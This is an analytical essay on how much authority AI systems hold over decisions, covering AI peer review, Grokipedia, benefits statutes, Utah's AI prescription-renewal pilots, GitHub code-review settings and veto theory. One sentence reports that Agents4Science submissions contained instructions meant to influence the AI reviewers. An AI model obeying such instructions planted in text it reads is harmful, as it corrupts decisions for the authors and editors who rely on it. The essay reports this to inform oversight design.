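Editors may also give up control without a dispute. In *Strategic Insights Into Editor Engagement With AI-Assisted Tools*, Waymouth, Slater and colleagues studied an AI-supported check at Frontiers that flags manuscripts with possible ethics problems. Either the handling editor or the publisher's editorial office can resolve a flag. Between September 2022 and November 2023, the share that handling editors resolved fell from 40% (2,899 of 7,394 checks) to 20% (2,170 of 10,692). It was 25% in early 2024, but the rise was not statistically significant.

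The editorial office resolved the remaining checks, so the decline doesn't show that editors handed ethics decisions to AI. Control moved from academics to the publisher's employees. Many editors seem never to have known they had this control. In a later survey, 33% were unaware of the check. Among those who left some or all checks alone, 67% of answers cited an expectation that the office would handle them. Only 16% of the editors contacted responded, and the researchers worked for Frontiers at the time of the study, though the result is not favorable to their employer.

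### How good AI reviews are

The case for giving AI more of this work rests partly on the quality of its reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. The study used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Among authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human reviews as high or very high quality.

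Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared human and AI reviews in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI reviews written with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two the winner changed with the order.

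*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, in case the AI judge simply preferred AI prose, and that the AI reviews kept their advantage. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, also preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. But the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they would have struggled to tell a correct criticism from a merely plausible one.

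EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that a separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%). This check seems more informative than the preferences, because a review's fluency doesn't affect whether its claims about a manuscript are true.

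*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) gathers several criticisms of the study. A language model generated the dimensions on which it later judged the reviews, and nobody checked them against dimensions chosen by people. The papers were mostly quantitative, and the former editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz nevertheless believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts. These criticisms make the AI reviews' win in nearly every pair less impressive, but they don't explain why the human reviews contained more errors.

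The study provides less evidence about editorial decisions. RapidPeer asks reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers or better choices about what to publish. A reviewer may be excellent at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether a paper matters. Turner concludes that an accountable person should decide which papers a field ought to read, though he thinks AI can do more of the work of improving them.

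The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence tested AI reviews in the live review process for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then critiqued and revised its own draft. It completed all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar each. The reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

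The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, finding them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

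Only 13.8% of those who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. This is a rough measure of the system's real authority, but more direct than a count of overrides. It may be too high or too low, since people chose whether to answer. It also mostly reflects ordinary reviewers. Just 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who help make the final recommendations, so the survey can't show how often the AI influenced an acceptance.

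### A conference where AI could reject papers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, gave AI reviewers more power. Its organisers wanted to study AI as both author and reviewer, and every accepted paper named an AI model as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then used both the AI and human reviews to choose the winners.

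Of the 253 papers, 79 reached the threshold and 48 were accepted. The AI scores therefore settled 174 of the 205 rejections (85%) before a human expert reviewed the paper. The AI reviewers collectively had a veto but no approval power, since a low average score rejected a paper without anyone having to adopt the result.

The three models scored papers differently, with averages of 2.3 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.2 for Gemini. A paper needed 12 points in total, so one that received 3 from both GPT-5 and Claude would reach a human expert only if Gemini gave it at least 6. The most generous model could therefore decide whether a person read the paper. Gemini's scores were also the furthest from those of human reviewers. On the 79 papers that people reviewed, they differed by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking"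 and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only the positive results.

These comparisons cover only papers that passed, so nobody knows how many of the 174 rejected papers a human expert would have liked. Rejecting such papers is the error that matters most for a veto. The organisers could have estimated how often it happened by sending a random sample of the rejected papers to human reviewers. They checked for manipulation and found two papers with instructions meant to influence the AI reviewers, neither of which was accepted.

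### Proposals for limiting the AI reviewer

In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (*Management Science*, 2026), Bhargava, Bana and colleagues propose a more restricted role for AI. A journal's own AI system would review each submission first, and the submission's authors would reply in writing or withdraw it. Human reviewers would then receive the manuscript, the AI review and the reply together. The AI could not recommend acceptance or rejection. The proposal is partly a response to "shadow AI", reviewers' private use of chatbots, which journals cannot see or measure.

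Even without a recommendation, the AI review can influence the decision through the people who read it. Bhargava and colleagues model each reviewer's report as a weighted average of the reviewer's own judgement and the AI's, with weight ω on the AI. If there are m reviewers, the variance of the error in the editor's estimate of a paper's quality is

ω²A + (1 − ω)²H/m,

where A is the error variance of the AI review and H that of one person's own judgement. More reviewers reduce the second term but not the first, because everyone reads the same AI review and shares its mistakes.

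In their example, three reviewers without AI produce an error variance of 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer and gives the other two half as much time again, so that total human time stays the same. It also adds an AI review that is noisier than a single human report. If the reviewers give the AI a weight of 20%, the variance falls slightly, to 0.463. The formula also gives the results for some arrangements that the example leaves out:

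| Panel, with the same total human time | Weight on the AI review | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers | none | 0.476 |
| Two reviewers | 20% | 0.463 |
| Two reviewers | 50% | 0.650 |
| Three reviewers | 20% | 0.385 |

The last row suggests that the improvement comes from the AI's extra information, and that dropping a reviewer loses most of it. A journal might still prefer two reviewers because a third is hard to find. But the smaller panel beats the original one only if reviewers give the AI a weight between about 15% and 31%. This range is narrow, and a journal can't keep reviewers within it just by telling them to.

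A journal can try to measure how much weight an AI report carries. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, suggests that journals randomly vary which reviewers receive the report and compare how much reviewers disagree when more or fewer of them have seen it. Journals could do this without knowing the papers' true quality. Showing the report only after reviewers have finished does not entirely remove its influence, because reviewers who know what the AI will check may investigate something else.

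In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) considers reviewers who let a chatbot write the report and don't read the paper. In the model, agreeing to review lowers a reviewer's payoff, a credible report raises it, and the extra effort of reading the paper lowers it by an amount that varies from person to person. Suppose the first two amounts are 3 and 5. Someone who would read the paper gains 2 minus the amount for reading, and so accepts only if that amount is less than 2. Someone who submits a chatbot's report gains 5γ − 3, where γ measures how convincing such reports look, and this is negative when γ is below 0.6.

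At that point everyone is willing to review. If reading takes less than 2 units of effort for 40% of potential reviewers, the share of reviewers who read the paper drops at once from 100% to 40%, so the journal has less information despite having more volunteers. When chatbots improve further, some of the conscientious reviewers stop reading too.

Before this threshold, Hakobyan advises editors to accept fewer papers, which improves selection and discourages authors from putting effort into polish that doesn't make a paper better. Beyond it, editors should accept more papers and invest in detecting referee reports written by chatbots. Detection raises the share of reports by people who read the paper, but polish influences only those people, so authors start competing on polish again. In the model, a reform must leave authors no worse off, and a higher acceptance rate compensates them for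 that effort.

The result depends on the assumption that a chatbot's report contains no information. That may be true when a careless reviewer uses a weak model, but it fits poorly with King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews contained fewer errors than those of paid experts. If the reports are informative, a journal whose reviewers all use the same chatbot still gets information but loses independent opinions. Its problem is then closer to the shared errors in Bhargava and colleagues' model, and discarding every AI-written report could make decisions worse.

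AI could also check human reviews instead of reviewing papers itself. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes that AI start by checking whether reviews support their claims, whether their ratings fit their reasoning and what they leave out, without replacing reviewers or chairs. In Fama and Jensen's terms, this is monitoring. The conference ICLR tried something similar in 2025, when software privately suggested improvements to the writers of more than 20,000 reviews. According to the Alignment journal, 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, so the software had some influence over the reviews but no right to change them.

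### Journals designed around AI

In *The editor's signature*, Floridi proposes "AI-born" journals, which would give AI far more of the work and build their procedures around what AI agents can reliably do. Software would handle formatting, forms and much other administration. An editor would still weigh the reviews and sign the decision, which means accepting responsibility for publishing a claim that might turn out to be false. Floridi estimates that an editor spends about five hours on a reviewed paper, two finding reviewers and three weighing the reviews and writing to the author. If only the search for reviewers were automated, the editor would still sign with an understanding of the reviews, but automating the rest as well would put the editor in the position of the foundation manager who signs files without reading them.

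MoltJournal, an experimental, not-for-profit journal for autonomous research agents, gives the editorial role itself to AI agents. Agents use the journal through a programming interface instead of web forms. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026), its rules are in a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions, and a public log records activities and decisions. The journal also records which model produced each contribution. Responsibility rests with the lasting human or organisational operators behind the agents, because agents are easy to copy, replace or rename.

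Several rules limit the agents' editorial power. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions and spend them on submissions, so they can't flood the journal without also helping to evaluate papers. An agent's editorial authority depends on its record. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, since copies of one model may make the same mistake. Agents judge a paper's soundness separately from its importance, and later criticism can change a published claim's standing.

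This comes close to a real decision right for AI, since an agent can settle an editorial question without a person adopting the decision. The right is less secure than the word "constitution" suggests, because Törnberg, who designed and runs the journal, can presumably amend the document or switch off the server. He discloses both roles and presents MoltJournal as an illustration, with experiments on different rules still to come. Until someone else examines the log, there is little reason to assume that the rules work as intended. Törnberg warns, for instance, that a credit system could reward quick, superficial reviews.

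### Encyclopedias and newsrooms

Online encyclopedias have given software editorial power over individual sentences. Elon Musk's company xAI opened Grokipedia in October 2025. Readers can suggest edits there, and xAI's language model, Grok, reviews them. On the English Wikipedia, the program ClueBot NG has removed vandalism since 2010. It scores each new edit and, if the score passes a threshold, restores the previous version of the article, usually before a person sees the edit.

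ClueBot NG and Grok both make decisions that take effect without human approval. ClueBot NG may revert a Wikipedia edit after it appears, but anyone, including the contributor, can easily restore the edit and report the mistake. Wikipedia's volunteers can also block the program. Grok reviews suggestions before they enter a Grokipedia article, and readers cannot directly add those it rejects, so it controls what enters the encyclopedia.

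ClueBot NG's operators also decide in advance what share of good edits it may wrongly revert, and derive the threshold from that limit. With a limit of one in a thousand, 100,000 good edits should lead to at most about 100 wrongful reversions. A stricter limit would protect more contributors but let more vandalism through. This works because people mostly agree on what vandalism is, so they can label examples and count the errors. People would not agree on the right answer for many of the suggestions Grok has to judge, such as a change to the account of a political dispute, so an error rate would have little meaning there.

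Software can have the same kind of power in a newsroom, even if journalists write and approve every article. If it arranges the home page by importance scores that an editor assigns, it only carries out the editor's choices. But if it picks the lead story by predicted clicks and changes the page without sign-off, it decides what most readers see first, and an editor who disagrees has to notice the change while the story still matters.

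## The power to approve: public benefits, prescriptions and code

A newspaper can let software choose its lead story without anyone's permission, but a government department has less freedom to let software decide benefit claims. The law gives the power to decide a claim to a minister, who usually acts through officials, so a computer's approval has legal force only if some rule treats it as the minister's decision.

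### Statutes that let a computer decide

Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows an official to make the Secretary of State's decisions about benefits, and gives the same power to "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The official responsible for the computer need not look at the individual claim. A claimant who disagrees with the computer's decision can ask the department to revise it and can then appeal to a tribunal, just as if an official had made it.

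Formally, this is a strong decision right, since the output takes effect without anyone adopting it. But according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, has insisted that it makes no automated decisions. The department says that automation replaces only rule-based processing steps and that the Secretary of State still makes the decisions. JUSTICE found that automation was nevertheless leading to significant errors in many cases.

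A step in a decision can be hard to distinguish from the decision itself. If software calculates a claimant's income and an official copies the figure into the award, the official has formally decided the claim, but the software has determined how much the claimant gets. The department's denial is therefore weak evidence of who has real authority.

Section 2 also leaves a department open to some legal challenges. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns that a lack of human oversight may amount to *fettering discretion*, which means applying a fixed rule when the law requires a public body to consider each case on its merits. Public bodies must also have due regard to equality, and a department would struggle to show this if it couldn't explain how a program reached a decision.

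Australia's Migration Act has a similar provision, section 495A, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. It lets the minister use computer programs, under the minister's control, to make any decision that migration law allows or requires the minister to make, and it treats the program's decision as the minister's own. In 2012 a senator asked what authority the immigration department had to rely on a program in SkillSelect, the system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The department replied, in Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), that section 495A covers the minister's power to issue invitations.

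The Act also lets the minister, under section 495B, replace certain computer-made decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant. That section gives no power to substitute a less favourable decision.

### A letter that was not a decision

Without a rule of this kind, an automated approval may have no legal effect, as happened in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed A$821,762.75 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer sent him a computer-generated letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which supposedly included the interest. Since that left only about A$17,000 for interest, the office appeared to have waived the rest. According to Accountants Daily, the officer had used a template for bulk letters and could not change the text or the interest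 calculation.

The tax office later told Pintarich that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more interest. Two of the three appeal judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, and that no official had gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

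The ruling lets an agency disown its software's output when the output favours a citizen, even though it seems to keep decisions in human hands. It could also hurt citizens when the output goes against them. Australia's main judicial review statute lets courts review "decisions", so if a computer sends someone a demand for money that no official has considered, the agency could argue that a court has nothing to review. *Deliberation and automation*, an article about the case, argues for a more flexible and modern interpretation of "decision". Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, also thinks the case raises the question of whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

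The precedent may be narrower than it looks. The letter system was not designed to decide waiver requests, and the officer had not decided this one. The letter was therefore closer to a clerical mistake than to the output of a program built to approve or refuse requests.

Australia has been slow to adopt general rules for automated decisions. In July 2023 a royal commission found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, was unlawful and recommended a legal framework for such decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it was still promising to develop the framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

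Kate Chaney, an independent MP, then introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which she presents as a way to prevent another Robodebt. Under the bill, agencies would have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and officials could override the result. The government seemed unlikely to support it and was still consulting on its own version in September 2026. A more modest reform will require privacy policies to include key details about automated decisions from 10 December 2026, according to HSF Kramer (2025). The disclosure may tell people that a computer is making decisions about them, but it doesn't settle when the law should recognise those decisions.

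For now, parliament examines each proposed power separately. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will ask whether a computer would make evaluative judgements, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports one parliamentary committee's concern that automation would fetter discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". That concern applies more to fixed rules than to a language model, which can respond to the details of a case but may give different answers to two applicants in the same circumstances.

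### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The US state of Utah agrees not to enforce certain rules against a particular company for a limited time, without declaring a computer's output to be a doctor's decision. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" jointly with the agency that regulates a profession. The *Utah Code* (Utah Legislature, 2024) defines these as agreements that permit a use of AI despite a law or rule that might impede it.

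The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

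The original list contained 192 drugs, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as blood thinners such as apixaban. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The list limits what the system may approve, but the system still has to judge each request because renewing a listed drug is not always sensible. For instance, the list includes ketorolac, a painkiller that US labelling limits to five days' use in tablet form, although the shortest renewal lasts 30 days.

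Under the agreement, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers satisfy clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. It sends complicated or worrying cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The system can therefore approve renewals but has only a limited power to refuse them.

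A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a doctor approves each one "directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A doctor who approves through the protocol has approved a rule and may never see the patient's file. The licensing division promised not to enforce several conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the system "solely by being the named prescriber". The office describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as untouched, which is true of their wording. Patients can still sue, but a doctor who only lends a name to Doctronic's renewals has little to fear from the regulator.

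The agreement gives the system authority in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

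The change matters because the old rule required only 250 prescriptions across 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 per drug. Many successful renewals for blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners. The original list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, ending advance review for the whole list would require at least 2,250 prescriptions, or about 12 per drug.

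### The doctors' objections and the early results

In April 2026 a doctor was still approving every prescription renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), so it was premature for Fortune (2026) to describe the system in January as prescribing medication with "no doctor required". The system's right to "authorize" renewals was nominal because a person still had to adopt each authorisation.

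The department was answering a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had objected to the agreement and complained of learning about it late. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. They feared that the system would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, mainly because doctors were still checking every renewal. This is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't address the objection to the third, in which at least 90% of renewals would never reach a reviewing doctor.

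The board only advises the department, so Utah's doctors could not use it to stop a pilot designed to give software the power to approve. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

The evidence so far is thin. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether to continue a drug. Operations began in January 2026, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy. Hooper Lundy also reports that, in later comparisons with the supervising doctors' decisions, the reported incidents were rated between "no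 risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Without the number of incidents and the number of renewals, those ratings can't show how often the system goes wrong.

Missing information is another concern. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should be required to have access to the health record from a patient's usual doctor (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Surescripts can show that a patient's dose has changed, but Doctronic depends on the patient to mention a new diagnosis or an abnormal blood test. A human doctor on a telehealth call often has the same problem, so the fairest comparison may be with that doctor rather than with one who has known the patient for years.

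### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health, a New York company, received broader authority over a much narrower set of drugs. In a pilot announced on 5 October 2026, its system examines adults with mild to moderate acne and can issue a first prescription. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate cases involving severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding, and it may not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful oral acne drug.

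In the first stage of Nolla's Utah program, two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly. In the third, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month and every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

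The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so Nolla cannot reach the third before late December 2026. A third company, Legion Health, has a pilot for psychiatric drugs with stricter agreement targets, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Its system must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000.

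| Company | Doctors approve in advance | Doctors review every case afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 renewals | Next 1,000 renewals | Random monthly checks |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, two doctors each | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month |

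The important change in each pilot comes at the second stage, when the system's approval starts to take effect by itself. A doctor who disagrees can no longer prevent the prescription, as in the first stage, and has to contact a patient who may already have taken the drug for several days. The delay will usually do little harm with an acne cream, but it could do a great deal with a blood thinner.

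### Software settings and code review

In software, a single setting can give or withhold the power to approve. Programmers who share a codebase usually propose changes as *pull requests*, and a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges one into the main version. On GitHub, a widely used code-sharing platform, a project's administrators choose the number.

GitHub made its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, generally available in April 2025. Under the rules GitHub published that year, Copilot could comment on a pull request but not approve it, so its review did not count towards the required approvals and could not block a merge. When Copilot wrote the code, the developer who had asked for the change could not give the required approval.

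An administrator can change the effect of an AI code review without changing the reviewer. In 2022, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators allow or forbid pull request approvals by automated workflows in Actions, its automation service. Without it, a programmer could use such an approval to merge code that no colleague had read. An administrator who allows these approvals can write a workflow that approves a change whenever an AI reviewer finds no fault. If the project requires one approval, the AI can then let code through by itself. If it requires two, a person must still agree. If it requires none, nobody's approval has any formal effect.

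These settings are easy to change, and outsiders rarely see them. A company's written policy may require human review of all code while its repository is set to accept an automated workflow's approval. To find out who holds the power to approve, an auditor would have to read the settings and the list of people who can change them.

Meta has applied automation to a more consequential approval, the review of privacy and safety risks that it carries out before changing Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, which would list the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. People would review a project if it raised new risks or the team wanted more advice, but not by default. Meta said it was automating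 only low-risk decisions, but internal documents NPR had seen showed the company considering automation in sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

This arrangement is weaker than Utah's in one respect. The team that wants to launch a feature also describes the feature to the system and later confirms that it has met the requirements. If the team answers the questionnaire optimistically, the system could grant an approval that a sceptical human reviewer would have withheld after a few questions. Doctronic's patients also describe their own condition, but its system can at least check their prescriptions against an outside record.

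### An AI arbitrator whose awards a person signs

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private alternatives to court cases, leaves final approval to a person. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary, analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

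The arbitrator's role is much like that of the doctors in the first stage of the Utah pilots, except that the association requires human approval permanently, while the Utah system can progress beyond the need for it. The AI therefore has no formal authority over the award, but it gains real authority if arbitrators sign without studying the evidence. This risk is serious because courts rarely overturn awards for factual errors, so the losing party may have no later chance to correct the mistake.

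Letting the parties correct the summary helps, because they know the dispute better than anyone and have a strong reason to read carefully. Their corrections protect them if the AI misinterprets their claims, but the human arbitrator still has to check how the AI weighs those claims, because it can weigh them badly even when the summary is correct.

### Releasing authority in stages

Utah's agreements list a narrow set of permitted decisions, grant authority in stages and include a rule for withdrawing it. The British and Australian statutes have no such list or stages, and each covers almost any decision in its field. The two parliaments wrote them when computers mainly applied fixed rules, which officials could check in advance by reading them. Nobody can check a language model that way, so a regulator has to judge it by its performance.

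Checking more cases makes it possible to detect rarer errors. If a system makes a serious error at rate r, the chance that it makes none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when r is 3/n. So a perfect record with 100 patients is compatible with a serious error rate of nearly 3%, and a perfect record over 250 prescriptions with a rate of about 1.2%. Nolla's 100 patients may be enough for acne creams, where most errors are mild, but 250 prescriptions seem rather few for drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding.

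Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of safety. A doctor who has seen the system's recommendation may accept it too readily, and a 95% target counts a trivial disagreement about a cream the same as a missed warning sign. Utah partly corrects for this by requiring care pathway pilots such as Nolla's to show that their systems missed no "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out prescribing by the system.

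Sampling gives weaker protection once the system acts alone. If doctors review a random 10% of a month's prescriptions and the system has made ten mistakes, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the sample contains none of them. With a 5% sample, the chance is 60%. Sampling can reveal a frequent fault within a few months, but it will usually miss a rare one, so reports from patients and pharmacists matter more as doctors review fewer prescriptions.

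The state can take back the companies' authority by ending their agreements at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. Neither company therefore has an immunity, in Hohfeld's terms. The office's director can also change Doctronic's protocol in writing. Changing Nolla's protocol requires all the parties to sign, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), but this gives Nolla little extra security because the state can cancel the agreement if the company refuses.

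Nolla's pilot also has a rule that automatically pauses the system's independent prescribing and restores full human review after a severe adverse event or critical system failure, so the pause doesn't depend on an official being willing to intervene. But the company itself must notice the event and report it within 24 hours. Every escalation uses a doctor's paid time, and the company charges patients from $4.99 a month, so the office's claim that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases to doctors is hard to believe. Utah plans to have outside auditors examine decision logs and test the systems. Their work will matter most in the third stage, when doctors no longer see most of the prescriptions.

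## The power to block: vetoes, denials and refusals

When doctors review a sample of the prescriptions that Doctronic's system renewed in Utah, they may find a drug that the patient should have stopped taking. A wrongly refused renewal is harder to find because it leaves no prescription to sample. The patient may have gone to another doctor or run out of pills.

Any mistaken veto is hard to detect, because it preserves the status quo and its only effect is that somebody doesn't receive a benefit. A mistaken approval lets something happen, so it usually leaves evidence, such as a payment or a side effect.

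### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the best-known theory of vetoes in *Veto Players* (2002). A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The *winset* of the status quo is the set of changes that every veto player prefers to it. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but cannot enlarge it.

Suppose a foundation spends 40% of its money on medical research, and any change needs the consent of both its board and its manager. The board would like to spend 50% and the manager 60%, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The board then accepts anything between 40% and 60%, and the manager anything between 40% and 80%, so they can agree on any figure from 40% to 60%. If the foundation also gives a veto to an AI system whose ideal is 45%, the system accepts only figures between 40% and 50%, which halves the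 range of possible agreements.

If the system aimed for 55% instead, it would accept anything up to 70%, and its veto would change nothing. Tsebelis calls this *absorption*. When all the choices lie on one scale, a new veto player whose ideal falls between those of the existing players blocks nothing they would have passed. An AI system that perfectly imitated the manager would be absorbed too. To make a difference, a veto must sometimes stop what the people in charge want, as VITAL's reported veto could have done at Deep Knowledge Ventures.

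A veto also gives its holder less power than it may seem to. Tsebelis stresses the advantage of the *agenda setter*, who chooses which proposal the others must accept or reject. If the manager makes the proposals, the outcome is about 60% without the system's veto and about 50% with it, but 50% is as far from the system's target as the original 40% was. To do better, the system would need some influence over what people propose.

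### How often a block is a mistake

The veto players in Tsebelis's theory know what they want, but an AI system can misjudge the requests it screens. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% are bad, and blocks 95% of the bad ones and 3% of the good ones. It would block 190 bad requests and 294 good ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 190 | 10 | 200 |
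| Good requests | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All requests | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

Of the 484 blocks, 294 (61%) are mistakes. The system blocks only a small share of good requests, but good requests are so common that the mistaken blocks outnumber the correct ones.

If a tenth of the people wrongly blocked appeal and all of them win, the institution corrects about 29 mistakes and leaves about 265 in place. An administrator who counted successful appeals would conclude that 6% of blocks were wrong. Checking the approvals would be even more reassuring, since only 10 of the 9,516 approved requests were bad.

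The veto may still be worth having. It stops 190 bad requests but also blocks 265 good ones, which is a net gain if a bad request does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The veto would therefore be a poor choice for fraudulent payments of the same size as honest ones, but an excellent choice for requests that might release a dangerous pathogen.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

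Many American health insurers require *prior authorisation*, meaning that they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their agreement beforehand. It is especially common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's insurance. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), these plans decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and denied 3.2 million. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

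Appeals therefore reversed roughly a tenth of all denials, and nobody re-examined the 2.8 million that weren't appealed. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unappealed denials were probably correct more often. But if even 40% of them were wrong, more than a million mistakes stood. A reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was unreasonable, since the doctor may have sent better records with the appeal.

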